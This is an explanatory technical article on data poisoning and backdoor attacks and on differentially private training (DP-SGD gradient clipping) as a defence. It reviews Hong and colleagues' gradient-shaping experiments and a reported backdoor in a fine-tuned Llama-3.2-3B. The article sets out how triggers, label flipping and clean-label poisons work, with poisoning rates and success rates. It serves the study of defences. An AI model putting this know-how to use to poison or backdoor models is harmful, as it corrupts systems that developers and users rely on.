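# Gradient Signatures of Data Poisoning and Gradient Shaping with Differentially Private Training

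## Gradients, data poisoning and differentially private training

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. Developers are exposed to such attacks because they often have to collect data from unvetted sources. Differentially private training, which comes from work on protecting personal records in databases, limits how much any single training example can change the model, so researchers have tried it as a defence against poisoning. Both the attack and the defence act on the gradient that training computes from each example.

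### Training by gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each training example, a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the example's label. The gradient of that loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving each parameter a small step in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient entry.

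Computing the loss over the whole dataset at every step is too expensive for large datasets. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore uses a small random sample, the batch, at each step. Every example in the batch yields its own per-example gradient, and the update follows their average:

θ ← θ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here θ stands for the parameters, g₁ to gₙ for the gradients of the n examples in the batch, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

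A toy model with two parameters, w and b, shows how one bad example affects this average. The model predicts w·x + b for an input x, and its loss is half the squared error. The gradient is then the error multiplied by the pair (x, 1). Suppose that w = 4, b = 2 and x = 0.75, so the model predicts 5. If the true label is 5.5, the error is −0.5 and the gradient is (−0.375, −0.5), which has length 0.625. If an attacker inserts the same input with the label 1, the error for that example is 4 and its gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5 and points the opposite way. In a batch with two copies of the clean example and one poisoned example, the average gradient is (0.75, 1). The update therefore lowers both parameters and moves the prediction further below 5.5, although the clean examples alone would have raised it.

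*Privacy-Preserving Models for Legal Natural Language Processing* (2022) explains that noise in the gradient is enough to protect the training examples because gradient descent accesses them only when it computes gradients. The same fact limits what a poisoner can do. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) assume a strong attacker, who may know the training data, the model and the learning algorithm, and who chooses how many poisoned examples to add and when. This attacker still cannot edit the parameters or the training code, and so can influence the model only through the gradients that the victim's algorithm computes from the poisoned examples. This influence accumulates because, once a poison gradient has changed the parameters, the algorithm computes all later gradients, including those from clean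 examples, at the changed parameters.

### What poisoners aim for

An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's accuracy on test data in general. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this "availability poisoning" because the aim is to make the system useless. In an early case, researchers wrote spam emails containing long runs of words that are common in legitimate mail, and a spam filter trained on these emails began to block legitimate mail as well. Label flipping is a cruder method in which the attacker gives examples wrong labels, but it may take a large percentage of poisoned examples to do serious damage.

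In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one or a few chosen inputs while its overall accuracy holds. *Data Poisoning and Differential Privacy*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Mądry, Amini and colleagues, 2018), gives an example from face recognition. An attacker adds several copies of one man's photograph to the training data, labeled as George Clooney, and the trained model then identifies that man as the actor.

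In a backdoor attack, the error depends on a pattern, called the trigger, rather than on particular inputs. The same notes describe an attack on a classifier of handwritten digits. The attacker adds a small mark to the corner of 100 random training images and changes their labels to "0". The shapes of the digits don't match the new labels, so the model learns to rely on the mark. It then predicts "0" for 90% of test images with the mark and still performs well on images without it.

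An attacker can implant a backdoor by poisoning a small fraction of the training data. *Amulet* (2025) presents a software library for testing how defences and attacks interact, and reports an experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of short texts. With 67 poisoned records among 67,349, the model gave the attacker's label to more than 98% of inputs containing the trigger, and its accuracy on clean text stayed within one percentage point of the unpoisoned model's. With six poisoned records, the attack was unreliable, with a success rate that averaged 19% and ranged from 2% to 34% between runs.

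Any of these attacks can also be clean-label, meaning that every poisoned example has a label that looks correct to a human. This restriction on the attacker is often realistic. For instance, someone who submits files to a malware database controls the files, but antivirus tools assign the labels. An attacker who wants a certain picture of a dog classified as a fish can slightly alter real pictures of fish until the network's internal representation of them is close to that of the dog. The altered pictures still look like fish to a person checking the data, so their labels appear correct.

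Indiscriminate attacks are usually noticed because they lower the accuracy that developers already monitor. Targeted and backdoor attacks barely change it, so a defence that works during training, without anyone having to detect the attack first, has some appeal.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised procedure. It requires that the procedure's results be almost equally probable whether or not a given record was in the data. Formally, a procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and for any set S of possible outcomes,

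Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When M is a training algorithm, an outcome is a trained model. Changing one training example can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small additive term δ. Practitioners keep δ far below one divided by the number of training examples.

The smaller ε is, the stronger the guarantee. At ε = 0 the result does not depend on the data, which also makes it useless. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is 22,026. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private training, rates the formal guarantee as strong for ε up to 1, reasonable up to 10, and weak to non-existent above 10.

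The definition of differential privacy applies no matter why a record changed, so it also covers poisoning. Suppose private training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a model that misclassifies a certain image. If an attacker inserts one poisoned example and ε = 1, that chance can rise to at most about 2.7%, however cleverly the attacker designed the example. At ε = 10, the bound is far above 100%, so it rules out nothing. The guarantee for several poisoned examples, called group privacy, weakens quickly as their number grows.

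The guarantee also depends on what "differ in one record" means. Many reported values of ε are for adding or removing a record, which fits a poisoned example that the attacker inserts. Altering an existing example amounts to one removal and one addition, so a guarantee that covers alteration is roughly twice as strong as one that covers only adding or removing a record at the same ε. Two papers that report the same ε may therefore have different guarantees.

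### One step of DP-SGD

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave it the form that is now standard, building on earlier versions for simpler models. They rejected the more obvious plan of adding noise to the finished parameters. Nobody has a useful, tight bound on how far one example can shift the parameters of a deep network, so noise sized for the worst case would ruin the model. A bound on each gradient, by contrast, is easy to impose. One step runs as follows:

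1. Draw a random batch, including each training example independently with a fixed probability.
2. Compute the per-example gradient g of every example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to the clipping norm C, replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the length of g. A gradient no longer than C stays as it is, and a longer one shrinks to length C without changing direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
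5. Add Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum, with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by the batch size, multiply by the learning rate and subtract the result from the parameters.

In the toy model above, let C = 1. The poison gradient (3, 4) has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so clipping divides it by 5 and leaves (0.6, 0.8). The two clean gradients, each of length 0.625, are unchanged and sum to (−0.75, −1). The batch sum is therefore (−0.15, −0.2), so before noise is added, the update points towards the true label again.

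Clipping reduces the poison's share of the update only if each example's gradient is clipped before averaging. Many developers clip gradients to keep training stable rather than for privacy, and they usually clip after averaging. In the example, the unclipped average was (0.75, 1), with length 1.25. Clipping that average to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), which is a shorter step in exactly the direction the attacker wanted. Per-example clipping makes the algorithm slower, because standard software computes the gradient of a whole batch at once and does not readily expose the individual gradients. *How to DP-fy ML* cites efficient implementations that run between 25% and 50% slower than their non-private counterparts.

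In an example this small, noise distorts the result more than clipping does. With σ = 1, each entry of the sum receives a random error with standard deviation 1, which is much larger than either entry of (−0.15, −0.2). In a batch of a thousand examples, the clean gradients that agree add up to something much larger while the noise stays the same size, so private training works better with large batches. Developers now apply differentially private training to sizeable models. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters whose entire training, including pretraining, was differentially private.

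Implementations use different divisors in step 6. The original algorithm and the version in *Beyond Membership* (2025) divide by the expected batch size, while others divide by the number of examples drawn. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual privacy analysis leaves this division out, and that with either divisor the true guarantee can be weaker than the stated one, particularly for models with many parameters. Their correction affects how much privacy a reported ε guarantees, but not the clipping, which happens before the division.

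### Privacy without much clipping, and clipping without privacy

Every step of DP-SGD adds to the privacy loss, and an accounting method adds up these losses over training to get the final ε. The result depends on σ, the share of the data in each batch, the number of steps and the chosen δ. Abadi and colleagues give an example with batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, for which their accounting gives ε ≈ 1.26 and the best earlier method gives 9.34. The reported ε is therefore an upper limit on how much one example can influence the model, and the actual influence may be smaller.

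The clipping norm C does not appear in this calculation. A larger C lets each example contribute more, but the noise grows in proportion and the two effects cancel, so ε does not indicate how severely the algorithm clipped. If C exceeds the length of every gradient, clipping changes nothing, but training with a high σ is still private, though probably inaccurate because of the noise. The opposite setting, with tight clipping and little noise, matters more for poisoning. Hong and colleagues ran DP-SGD and a variant of it with clipping norms from 8 down to 0.1 and noise multipliers as low as 10⁻⁷. At that level of noise, one example can shift the sum of gradients by ten million standard deviations, so the formal guarantee is worthless, but clipping works as it would in a private run. They chose such settings because they wanted resistance to poisoning with little loss of accuracy, regardless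 of privacy.

### Gradient shaping and the removal of suspicious data

Hong and colleagues proposed gradient shaping in 2020 as a requirement for any general defence against poisoning: it should bound the magnitude of gradients during training and minimise the differences in orientation between poison gradients and clean ones. They had observed both kinds of difference in several attacks, and they took DP-SGD as an existing tool that might limit them. (Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Shaping*, use the same name for something unrelated, a method that makes backdoors harder to detect.)

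It is unclear how well DP-SGD fits the requirement. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) write in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy* that clipping reduces the magnitude of irregular gradients and noise adjusts their direction. The effect of clipping is straightforward, but the effect of noise is less clear, because DP-SGD adds random noise once, to the sum over the batch. The noise randomly changes the direction of the whole update and does not turn the poison gradient in particular towards the clean ones.

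The older approach, called data sanitisation or outlier removal, is to find the poisoned examples and delete them before training. One early method, RONI, tests each example and leaves it out if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. Later methods look for outliers or clusters in the network's internal representations. When removal succeeds, it is more thorough than clipping, because a clipped example still contributes a gradient of length up to C each time it enters a batch. In the *Amulet* experiments, a related method called ONION, which deletes out-of-place words from a text, held the backdoor's success rate near 8% whether the attacker had poisoned six records or 3,367, and lowered accuracy by about two points. However, the trigger was the meaningless string "cf", which is the kind of word ONION is designed to delete.

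Defenders can remove poison only if they can recognise it, and attackers can make it hard to recognise. RONI gets little signal from a targeted poison that leaves general accuracy intact, and a later version adapted to targeted attacks works only if the defender already knows which inputs the attacker is targeting. NIST notes that sanitisation works better when the poison makes up a relatively large fraction of the data than when the attack is stealthy. It also cites a result that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data.

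DP-SGD requires no such judgement about individual examples, but because it treats them all alike, it clips every long gradient, including those of clean examples that are hard to learn. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and hypothesise only a "disproportionate impact on poison examples". The case for gradient shaping therefore depends on whether, and in which attacks, poison gradients are longer than clean ones.

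## Why poisoned examples produce larger and differently oriented gradients

The length of an example's gradient depends largely on how wrong the model's prediction for it is. A poisoned example often has a label that contradicts what the model has learned from clean data, so the prediction is badly wrong and the gradient is long. For logistic regression, a short calculation gives the exact size of this effect.

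### The gradient in logistic regression

Logistic regression multiplies each entry of an input x by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, z = w·x. It then converts the score into the probability that the label y is 1, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss is −log p if the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) if it is 0.

The gradient follows in two steps. First, p changes with the score at the rate p(1 − p). For an example with label 1, the loss therefore changes with the score at the rate −(1/p) · p(1 − p) = p − 1. For label 0 the same calculation gives p, so in both cases the rate is p − y, the prediction minus the label. Second, the score changes with the weights at the rate x. Multiplying the two rates gives

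gradient = (p − y) · x

The gradient lies along the same line as the input. The sign of the error p − y determines the gradient's direction along that line, and the size of the error and the length of the input together determine the gradient's length.

Suppose an input has length 1 and true label 1, and the model assigns that label a probability of 0.95. The error is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so the clean gradient has length 0.05. If an attacker inserts the same input with the label 0, the error is 0.95 and the gradient has length 0.95, which is 19 times as long. Because the two errors have opposite signs, the gradients point in opposite directions and their cosine similarity is −1.

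Flipping the label on an otherwise identical input multiplies the gradient's length by p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. This ratio is 1 for an untrained model that gives every input a probability of 50%, 4 at 80% confidence and 99 at 99%. The ratio grows mostly because the clean gradient shrinks. Between 50% and 99% confidence, the error on the clean example falls from 0.5 to 0.01, while the error on the poisoned example only about doubles, from 0.5 to 0.99. The error can never exceed 1, so an attacker who wants a still longer gradient has to supply an input with a larger norm.

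*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) uses the same formula to explain why ordinary backdoor attacks work poorly when gradients are clipped. These attacks rely on a large error. Doubling the error while keeping the input's length fixed halves the number of poisoned examples needed for the same effect. With clipping, once a gradient reaches the clipping norm, a larger error no longer increases its size.

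The formula also implies that clean examples can have differently oriented gradients, so a difference in orientation isn't by itself a sign of poison. Pixel values are normally zero or positive, so the cosine between two images is too. If their labels differ, their errors have opposite signs, which makes the cosine between their gradients zero or negative even when both images are clean. The gradients of clean examples from different classes therefore partly cancel in every batch.

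### The last layer of a neural network

A neural network that sorts inputs into several classes ends in a layer much like logistic regression. The earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers h, its internal representation, and the last layer computes one score per class from h. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) derives the result for this case, which has the same form as before. The loss changes with the score of class k at a rate of pₖ − yₖ, where pₖ is the probability the network gives class k, and yₖ is 1 if the example is labeled as class k and 0 otherwise. The gradient for the weights of class k is therefore (pₖ − yₖ) · h.

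Now suppose there are ten classes, and the network gives 95% to the true class and spreads the other 5% evenly over the remaining nine. The list of ten errors has length 0.053 for the correct label and 1.375 for a wrong one, so the ratio is 26 rather than 19. The cosine is −0.73 rather than −1 because the poison gradient lowers the score of the true class, which directly opposes the clean gradient, but also raises the score of the attacker's class, which the clean gradient barely affects.

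The gradients of earlier layers also depend on the weights and activations between them and the output, so they have no such simple formula. *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018) argues that common ways of initialising weights and normalising activations keep these factors similar across examples, so most of the variation in gradient length comes from the final layer. *Online Importance Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Optimization* (2023) makes a similar simplification and uses only the length of the error list to weight examples for sampling.

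This extension explains how a clean-label poison can have a large gradient. In the attack that hides a dog's representation in a picture of a fish, the last layer receives only h, which resembles the representation of a dog. A network that is confident about dogs therefore makes a large error on this example, just as it would on a picture of a dog with a flipped label.

### Feature collision and feature insertion

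Hong and colleagues divide poisoning into two mechanisms according to what the poison teaches. In feature collision, the poisoned example has the same features as clean examples but a label that contradicts theirs. Label flipping is the plainest case. In feature insertion, the example contains a feature that the clean data lack, such as a backdoor trigger, and the model learns to associate that feature with the attacker's label. (Some other authors, including Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, use "Feature Collision" as the name of the dog-and-fish attack itself. Hong and colleagues would expect that attack to use both mechanisms.)

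A collision between poisoned and clean examples should leave a lasting difference between their gradients, because the model can't reduce its error on the poison without increasing its error on the clean examples. Suppose a training set contains 108 clean copies of an input for every poisoned copy with the opposite label. Logistic regression reaches its lowest loss when it gives the clean label a probability of 108/109, or about 99.1%. If the input has length 1, each clean gradient then has a length of about 0.009 and each poison gradient about 0.991. Further training leaves the ratio of these lengths at 108 and the cosine between the clean and poison gradients at −1.

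Inserting a trigger lets the model fit both the clean and the poisoned example. The input gains one more entry, equal to 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, so the poisoned example now has the same x as before, the trigger and the label 0. At first the trigger's weight is zero, and the model still assigns 95% probability to label 1. The poison gradient has length 1.34, about 27 times that of the clean one. Only poisoned examples have a gradient for the trigger's weight, so clean examples don't counteract changes to it. Once this weight has fallen to about −5.9, the model assigns 95% probability to the attacker's label when the trigger is present, and the poison gradient is only 1.4 times as long as the clean one. If the weight falls to −10, the ratio is 0.02. The model can still classify inputs without the trigger as before.

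In this small model the cosine stays at −0.71 because the inputs fix the directions. A neural network can also change its internal representation to separate triggered inputs from clean ones. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a single artificial neuron that can learn one such feature. When they trained all its parameters by gradient descent on poisoned data, the feature it learned had between 60% and 95% of the greatest possible overlap with the trigger. In their analysis, the loss of clean accuracy grows only with the square of the poisoned share, so a small share causes very little loss. A model that learns the trigger as a separate feature need not change its treatment of clean data much, so the conflict between the clean and poisoned gradients should weaken.

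### The measurements on FashionMNIST

Hong and colleagues tested these expectations on FashionMNIST, a set of 60,000 grayscale training images (28 by 28 pixels) of clothing in ten classes. They trained models on poisoned data and averaged the gradients of the clean and poisoned examples separately over each epoch, or pass through the training set. They then computed the magnitude ratio and cosine similarity between the two averages.

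For collision, they laid images of coats over images of dresses and labeled the results "dress". The blending ratio ran from 0 (an unaltered dress) to 1 (a coat mislabeled as a dress). In the first experiment, they added 100 such images to 10,800 clean ones, half dresses and half coats, and trained a linear model from scratch for 40 epochs. They call the model linear regression here and logistic regression elsewhere, but the gradient is (prediction − label) × input in both. In the second experiment, they took a network with two hidden layers, already trained on all of FashionMNIST, and retrained it for 20 epochs with the same 100 poisoned images in the data.

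For insertion, they retrained the same network after adding patched copies of 1% of the training images, or about 600. Each copy had a white square in its top-left corner and the label "coat". The square was 1, 4, 7, 10 or 14 pixels on each side, so the largest covered a quarter of the image. They drew the images from any class, so some were presumably already coats and correctly labeled.

| Experiment | Magnitude ratio | Cosine similarity |
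|---|---|---|
| Collision, linear model trained from scratch | High throughout; fluctuates less with stronger blends | Below 0; fluctuates less with stronger blends |
| Collision, trained network retrained | Higher than from scratch; rises with stronger blends | Below 0; approaches −1 with stronger blends |
| Insertion, trained network retrained | High in the early epochs, then falls towards 0 | Clear difference in the early epochs, then moves towards 0 |

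The higher ratio in retraining follows from the formula. A network that has already learned the clean data makes small errors on it, so the clean gradients are small from the first step, while the blended images still produce large errors. A model trained from scratch starts with similar errors on both groups, and the difference develops during training. The formula also explains the effect of blending. A dress with a faint coat blended over it is still mostly a dress, so its label is nearly right, but the label becomes wrong when the coat is at full strength.

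The collision signature lasts through training, which agrees with their later experiment on the dress and coat images. With randomly flipped labels amounting to 40% of the clean examples, the linear model matched more than 80% of the clean labels but fewer than 30% of the flipped ones over 40 epochs. It never learned most of the poisoned examples, so its errors on them remained large.

Under insertion, both differences fade because the network learns the patch. Hong and colleagues conclude that it learns the new feature "with minimal collisions with the existing features". The ratio was near zero by the end of retraining, which means the average poison gradient was then much shorter than the average clean one. This is plausible, since hundreds of poisoned images shared one obvious feature and one label, whereas the clean data include items that are hard to tell apart. Clipping can therefore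 restrain this kind of backdoor mainly in the early epochs, before the network has learned it.

Studies of other backdoors found a similar pattern. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), the loss dropped much faster on backdoor examples than on clean ones under all nine attacks tested. In six of them, the backdoor loss was almost zero after two epochs. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, recorded gradients while training a deeper network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The attack blended a faint trigger into the whole picture. The poison gradients were much larger than the clean ones at every poisoning rate and trigger strength, and the difference was greatest in the early epochs.

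The speed of fading depends on how easily the network learns the trigger. In the same benchmark, the loss fell more slowly on images with a small patch than on clean images, although the backdoor eventually worked. The suggested reason is that random changes to the training images, such as cropping, interfered with such a small patch.

### From three experiments to all poisoning attacks

Hong and colleagues generalized from these experiments, concluding that the two differences are common to data poisoning attacks. They supported this with a table of nine earlier attacks, which lists a high magnitude ratio for all of them. The orientation difference is listed as high for the six indiscriminate attacks and as "unstable" or high for the three targeted ones. Hong and colleagues predicted these entries rather than measuring them. They identified the mechanism each attack uses and assumed that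 its gradients would behave as in the matching FashionMNIST experiment. When they later tested defences, they measured gradients under two of the nine attacks, one indiscriminate and one targeted. For the other seven, they relied only on the argument from mechanism.

Later authors have repeated the conclusion without this qualification. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) cites the paper for the statement that larger norms and different orientations are the main artefacts of gradients computed in the presence of poison. The mechanistic argument is reasonable where a label plainly contradicts a model's confident prediction, but it does not cover every attack. For example, Yang and colleagues found that the clean-label poisons responsible for an attack's success were not the examples with the highest loss.

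### What the average of a group measures

Hong and colleagues treat the average gradient of a group as an estimate of an individual gradient in it. But the length of the average depends on both the lengths of the individual gradients and how closely their directions agree. If a hundred gradients of length 1 all point the same way, their average has length 1. If they are at right angles to one another, their sum has length √100 = 10 and their average has length 0.1. The magnitude ratio between the first group and the second is therefore 10, even though every gradient in both groups has the same length.

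A quantity called gradient diversity separates the two influences. Yin, Pananjady and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Diversity*, define it as the sum of the squared lengths of the individual gradients, divided by the squared length of their sum:

Δ = (‖g₁‖² + … + ‖gₙ‖²) / ‖g₁ + … + gₙ‖²

For n identical gradients Δ is 1/n, and for n gradients at right angles it is 1, as *GIFT* (2026) sets out in a short proof. Rearranging the definition gives the length of the average as r/√(nΔ), where r is the typical length of one gradient (the root mean square). Using the subscripts p for poisoned and c for clean, the ratio that Hong and colleagues measured is therefore

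(r_p / r_c) · √(n_c Δ_c / (n_p Δ_p))

The first factor compares the lengths of individual gradients, and the second depends only on the size of each group and how closely its gradients align. The second factor can be large even when the individual lengths are equal. If all the gradients were at right angles to one another, the group sizes alone would give a ratio of √108, or about 10, for 10,800 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones.

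Real gradients fall somewhere between identical and orthogonal, and there is evidence that poison gradients point in more similar directions than clean ones. *BackdoorBench* measured this similarity directly and found it much higher among the poisoned examples, especially in early epochs. It attributes the difference to the poisoned examples all pushing towards one class, while the clean ones push towards many. An earlier version of the benchmark describes its gradient lengths as "norms of average gradient", so its finding that poison gradients are larger may partly result from this similarity. Clean gradients also diverge as training proceeds. *Scaling Distributed Training with Adaptive Summation* (2020) compared the gradients that 64 processors computed from different portions of data while training an image model and a language model. The gradients pointed in similar directions at first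 but soon became nearly orthogonal, which shortens their average even if the individual gradients keep their length.

In the dress and coat experiment, the choice of groups alone produces some of the difference in gradient length. Before training, a linear model with zero weights gives every image a probability of 50%, so each gradient is half as long as its image. Suppose the average coat and the average dress both have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.6. The gradients of clean coats and clean dresses have opposite signs and largely cancel, so the clean average has length 0.22. The gradients of a hundred coats labelled "dress" all have the same sign, so their average has length 0.5, which is 2.2 times the clean average. A hundred correctly labelled dresses would give the same ratio. The two groups differ only in their cosine with the clean average, which is −0.45 for the mislabelled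 coats and +0.45 for the dresses.

Late in training, the cosine can also be misleading. When a model reaches the lowest loss on its training data, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, so the sum over the poisoned examples is exactly opposite to the sum over the clean ones. Dividing each sum by its number of examples gives averages with a cosine of −1 and a magnitude ratio of n_c/n_p. This holds for any split of the training set, so 100 ordinary images picked at random from 10,900 would have a ratio of 108 and a cosine of −1. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) uses this balance in an attack that searches for poisoned examples whose gradients cancel the clean gradients at parameters the attacker has chosen.

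Hong and colleagues do not discuss the balance, but some of their results fit it closely. In their tests of indiscriminate attacks, they trained the linear model on 10,800 clean and 4,320 poisoned examples, so n_c/n_p was 2.5. Without a defence, the average magnitude ratio was 2.527 under random label flipping and 2.497 under a much stronger attack that uses very different poison. This is most likely because both models were close to their lowest loss, where the ratio reflects the number of poisoned examples and not the length of each one's gradient.

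The balance can't account for all the measurements. In the insertion experiment, it would have produced a ratio of about 100 and a cosine of −1, but both moved towards zero. In a test with a single poisoned record among 10,000 clean ones from another dataset, the ratio averaged 7.46 during retraining, far below the 10,000 that an exact balance would require. Similarity among poisoned gradients can't explain that ratio either, because there was only one poisoned record, although differences among the clean gradients can still shorten their average.

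### Why clipping depends on individual lengths

DP-SGD clips each gradient separately, so its effect depends on the lengths of individual gradients, not the length of their average. Suppose that clean gradients have length 1, poison gradients have length 10, and the two groups are the same size and agree equally in direction. The poison average is then 10 times as long as the clean average. Clipping at C = 1 shortens each poison gradient to length 1 and leaves the clean gradients unchanged, so the ratio falls to 1. If instead every gradient has length 1 and the ratio of 10 comes entirely from the poison gradients' agreement in direction, clipping at C = 1 changes nothing, and clipping at C = 0.5 halves every gradient and leaves the ratio at 10.

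A high ratio between group averages therefore doesn't show that clipping will help. Hong and colleagues infer from their group averages that individual poison gradients are longer than clean ones on average. The formula for logistic regression supports this inference when the examples are mislabelled and the model is confident. But their measurements don't show how much longer the individual gradients were, which a defender needs to know to choose C.

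Once clipping has limited every gradient to length C, the attacker's influence depends on the number of poisoned examples and on how strongly the clean gradients agree. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) proves that, in linear and logistic regression, an attacker with P poisoned examples can hold the model at a given set of parameters if and only if the clipped clean gradients there sum to a vector of length at most P · C. For example, cancelling 10,000 clean gradients, each of length C after clipping, takes 10,000 poisoned examples if the gradients all point the same way, but only 100 if they are at right angles to one another, because their sum then has length 100C.

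*Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) describes an efficient way to compute the length of every example's gradient in a standard network. DP-SGD already has to compute these lengths to clip the gradients. In an experiment where researchers know which examples are poisoned, they could compare the gradient lengths of poisoned and clean examples at each epoch and count how many of each exceed the clipping threshold C.

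## DP-SGD tested against label flipping and targeted poisons

Hong and colleagues tested DP-SGD against indiscriminate and targeted attacks. It reduced the harm from random label flipping and stopped most targeted attacks that used a single poisoned example. It made targeted attacks with several poisoned examples harder but did not stop them, and it failed against an indiscriminate attack that repeats a few examples thousands of times. Clipping's effect on a batch explains much of this pattern.

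### The effect of clipping on a batch

Suppose that in a batch of 100 examples, every clean gradient has length 0.05, and every poison gradient has length 0.95 and points the opposite way. Logistic regression produces these lengths when the inputs have length 1 and the model is 95% confident in the correct label. If k examples are poisoned, the clean gradients sum to a length of (100 − k) · 0.05 and the poison gradients to k · 0.95. These are equal at k = 5, so the gradients of five poisoned examples cancel those of the 95 clean ones.

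Clipping at C = 0.1 doesn't change the clean gradients and shortens each poison gradient to 0.1. The attacker now needs about 33 poisoned examples, because 67 · 0.05 is roughly 33 · 0.1. With C = 0.05 or less, every gradient in the batch has the same length and the attacker needs 50. Lowering C further doesn't raise this number, because it shortens clean and poison gradients equally.

Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization*, describe the fully clipped case as a vote in which each example counts equally, whatever the length of its gradient. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to judge how one sentence relates to another, and mislabelled a growing share of the training examples. With 30% of the labels wrong, per-example clipping raised test accuracy from 68.1% to 73.7%, and the mislabelled examples exceeded the clipping threshold far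 more often than the others. The advantage disappeared when about 50% of the labels were wrong, which is consistent with the calculation. However, these runs used zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates gradients from changes in the loss when the parameters shift at random. They did not test wrong labels with ordinary gradients, and with ordinary gradients and the original labels, clipping improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

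The calculation assumes that all the clean gradients point the same way. If they partly cancel, so that their sum is a tenth as large, a single unclipped poison gradient outweighs the rest of the batch. Clipping at 0.05 raises the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs to about nine, compared with 50 when the clean gradients align. Clipping still makes the attack much harder, but the attacker needs far less than a majority of the batch.

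Poisoned examples can cancel the gradient from clean examples without changing the model's prediction. Suppose the clean and poisoned examples are copies of one input with opposite labels. If five of a hundred copies are poisoned, training stops at 95% confidence in the correct label, and clipping at 0.1 raises this to 99.5%. With or without clipping, the predicted label changes only once the poisoned copies outnumber the clean ones. Clipping matters more for an input with no clean copies in the training data, such as the test input chosen in a targeted attack. The prediction for that input depends on how far the poison has moved parameters that many inputs share, and clipping limits this movement.

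### What noise adds

The noise added at each step moves the parameters in a random direction, so it helps the attacker as often as it hinders. It can hide a poison's influence if that influence is small compared with the noise, but over many steps the noise partly cancels out while the poison's influence accumulates.

For example, a training set of 10,000 examples with batches of 100 takes 5,000 steps for 50 epochs. A single poisoned example enters 50 of those steps. If its gradient always has the maximum length C and the same direction, its contributions add up to 50C. Over all 5,000 steps, the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of √5,000 · σC, or about 71σC. At σ = 1, the noise is therefore larger than the contribution of one poisoned example, but ten similar examples contribute 500C, about seven times the noise. At σ = 0.01, the noise is only about 0.7C, far less than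 the contribution of one poisoned example.

The defender needs ten times as much noise to hide ten poisoned examples as thoroughly as one. That noise also obscures the gradients of clean examples, and it affects every parameter, including those the attacker isn't targeting.

### The design of the experiments

Hong and colleagues used the Purchase-100, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. Purchase-100 contains customers' purchase records with 100 entries each, which the model sorts into 100 styles of shopping. They trained on 10,000 of these records. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. They mainly used logistic regression for Purchase-100, a network of fully connected layers for FashionMNIST and a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. For the indiscriminate attacks, they again used the linear model that separates coats from dresses.

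The researchers first tried clipping norms of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.1 without noise. They then fixed the clipping norm at a value that had worked well and varied the noise multiplier, from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1 for indiscriminate attacks and from 0.001 to 4 for targeted ones. They did no privacy accounting, so the results have no ε values. They also chose the best settings based on how the attacks fared. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect could not do this, so the reported figures are somewhat optimistic.

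Their main measure of harm is the relative accuracy drop, the accuracy a model loses as a share of the clean model's accuracy. A fall from 80% to 72%, for instance, is a relative drop of 0.1. They use this measure both for accuracy lost to poison and for accuracy lost to the defence. For targeted attacks they also report the attack success rate, the share of chosen test inputs that the model misclassifies as the attacker wanted.

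### Random label flipping

In the first test, the attacker added coats and dresses with flipped labels, up to 40% of the number of clean examples. Hong and colleagues trained the linear model for 40 epochs with Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each parameter, and with a differentially private version of it. At the 40% level, the relative accuracy drop was 0.028 without a defence and 0.011 with clipping at C = 4. Clipping norms of 1 and 0.1 did no better, and adding noise at C = 4 made the drop larger than clipping alone. The average ratio of poison to clean gradient magnitudes fell only slightly, from 2.527 to 2.221.

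Clipping thus removed more than half of the damage, but the damage was small to begin with. With accuracy around 80%, a relative drop of 0.028 is about two percentage points. At the 40% level, flipped examples make up only 29% of the whole training set, and a linear model mostly fits the majority even without clipping.

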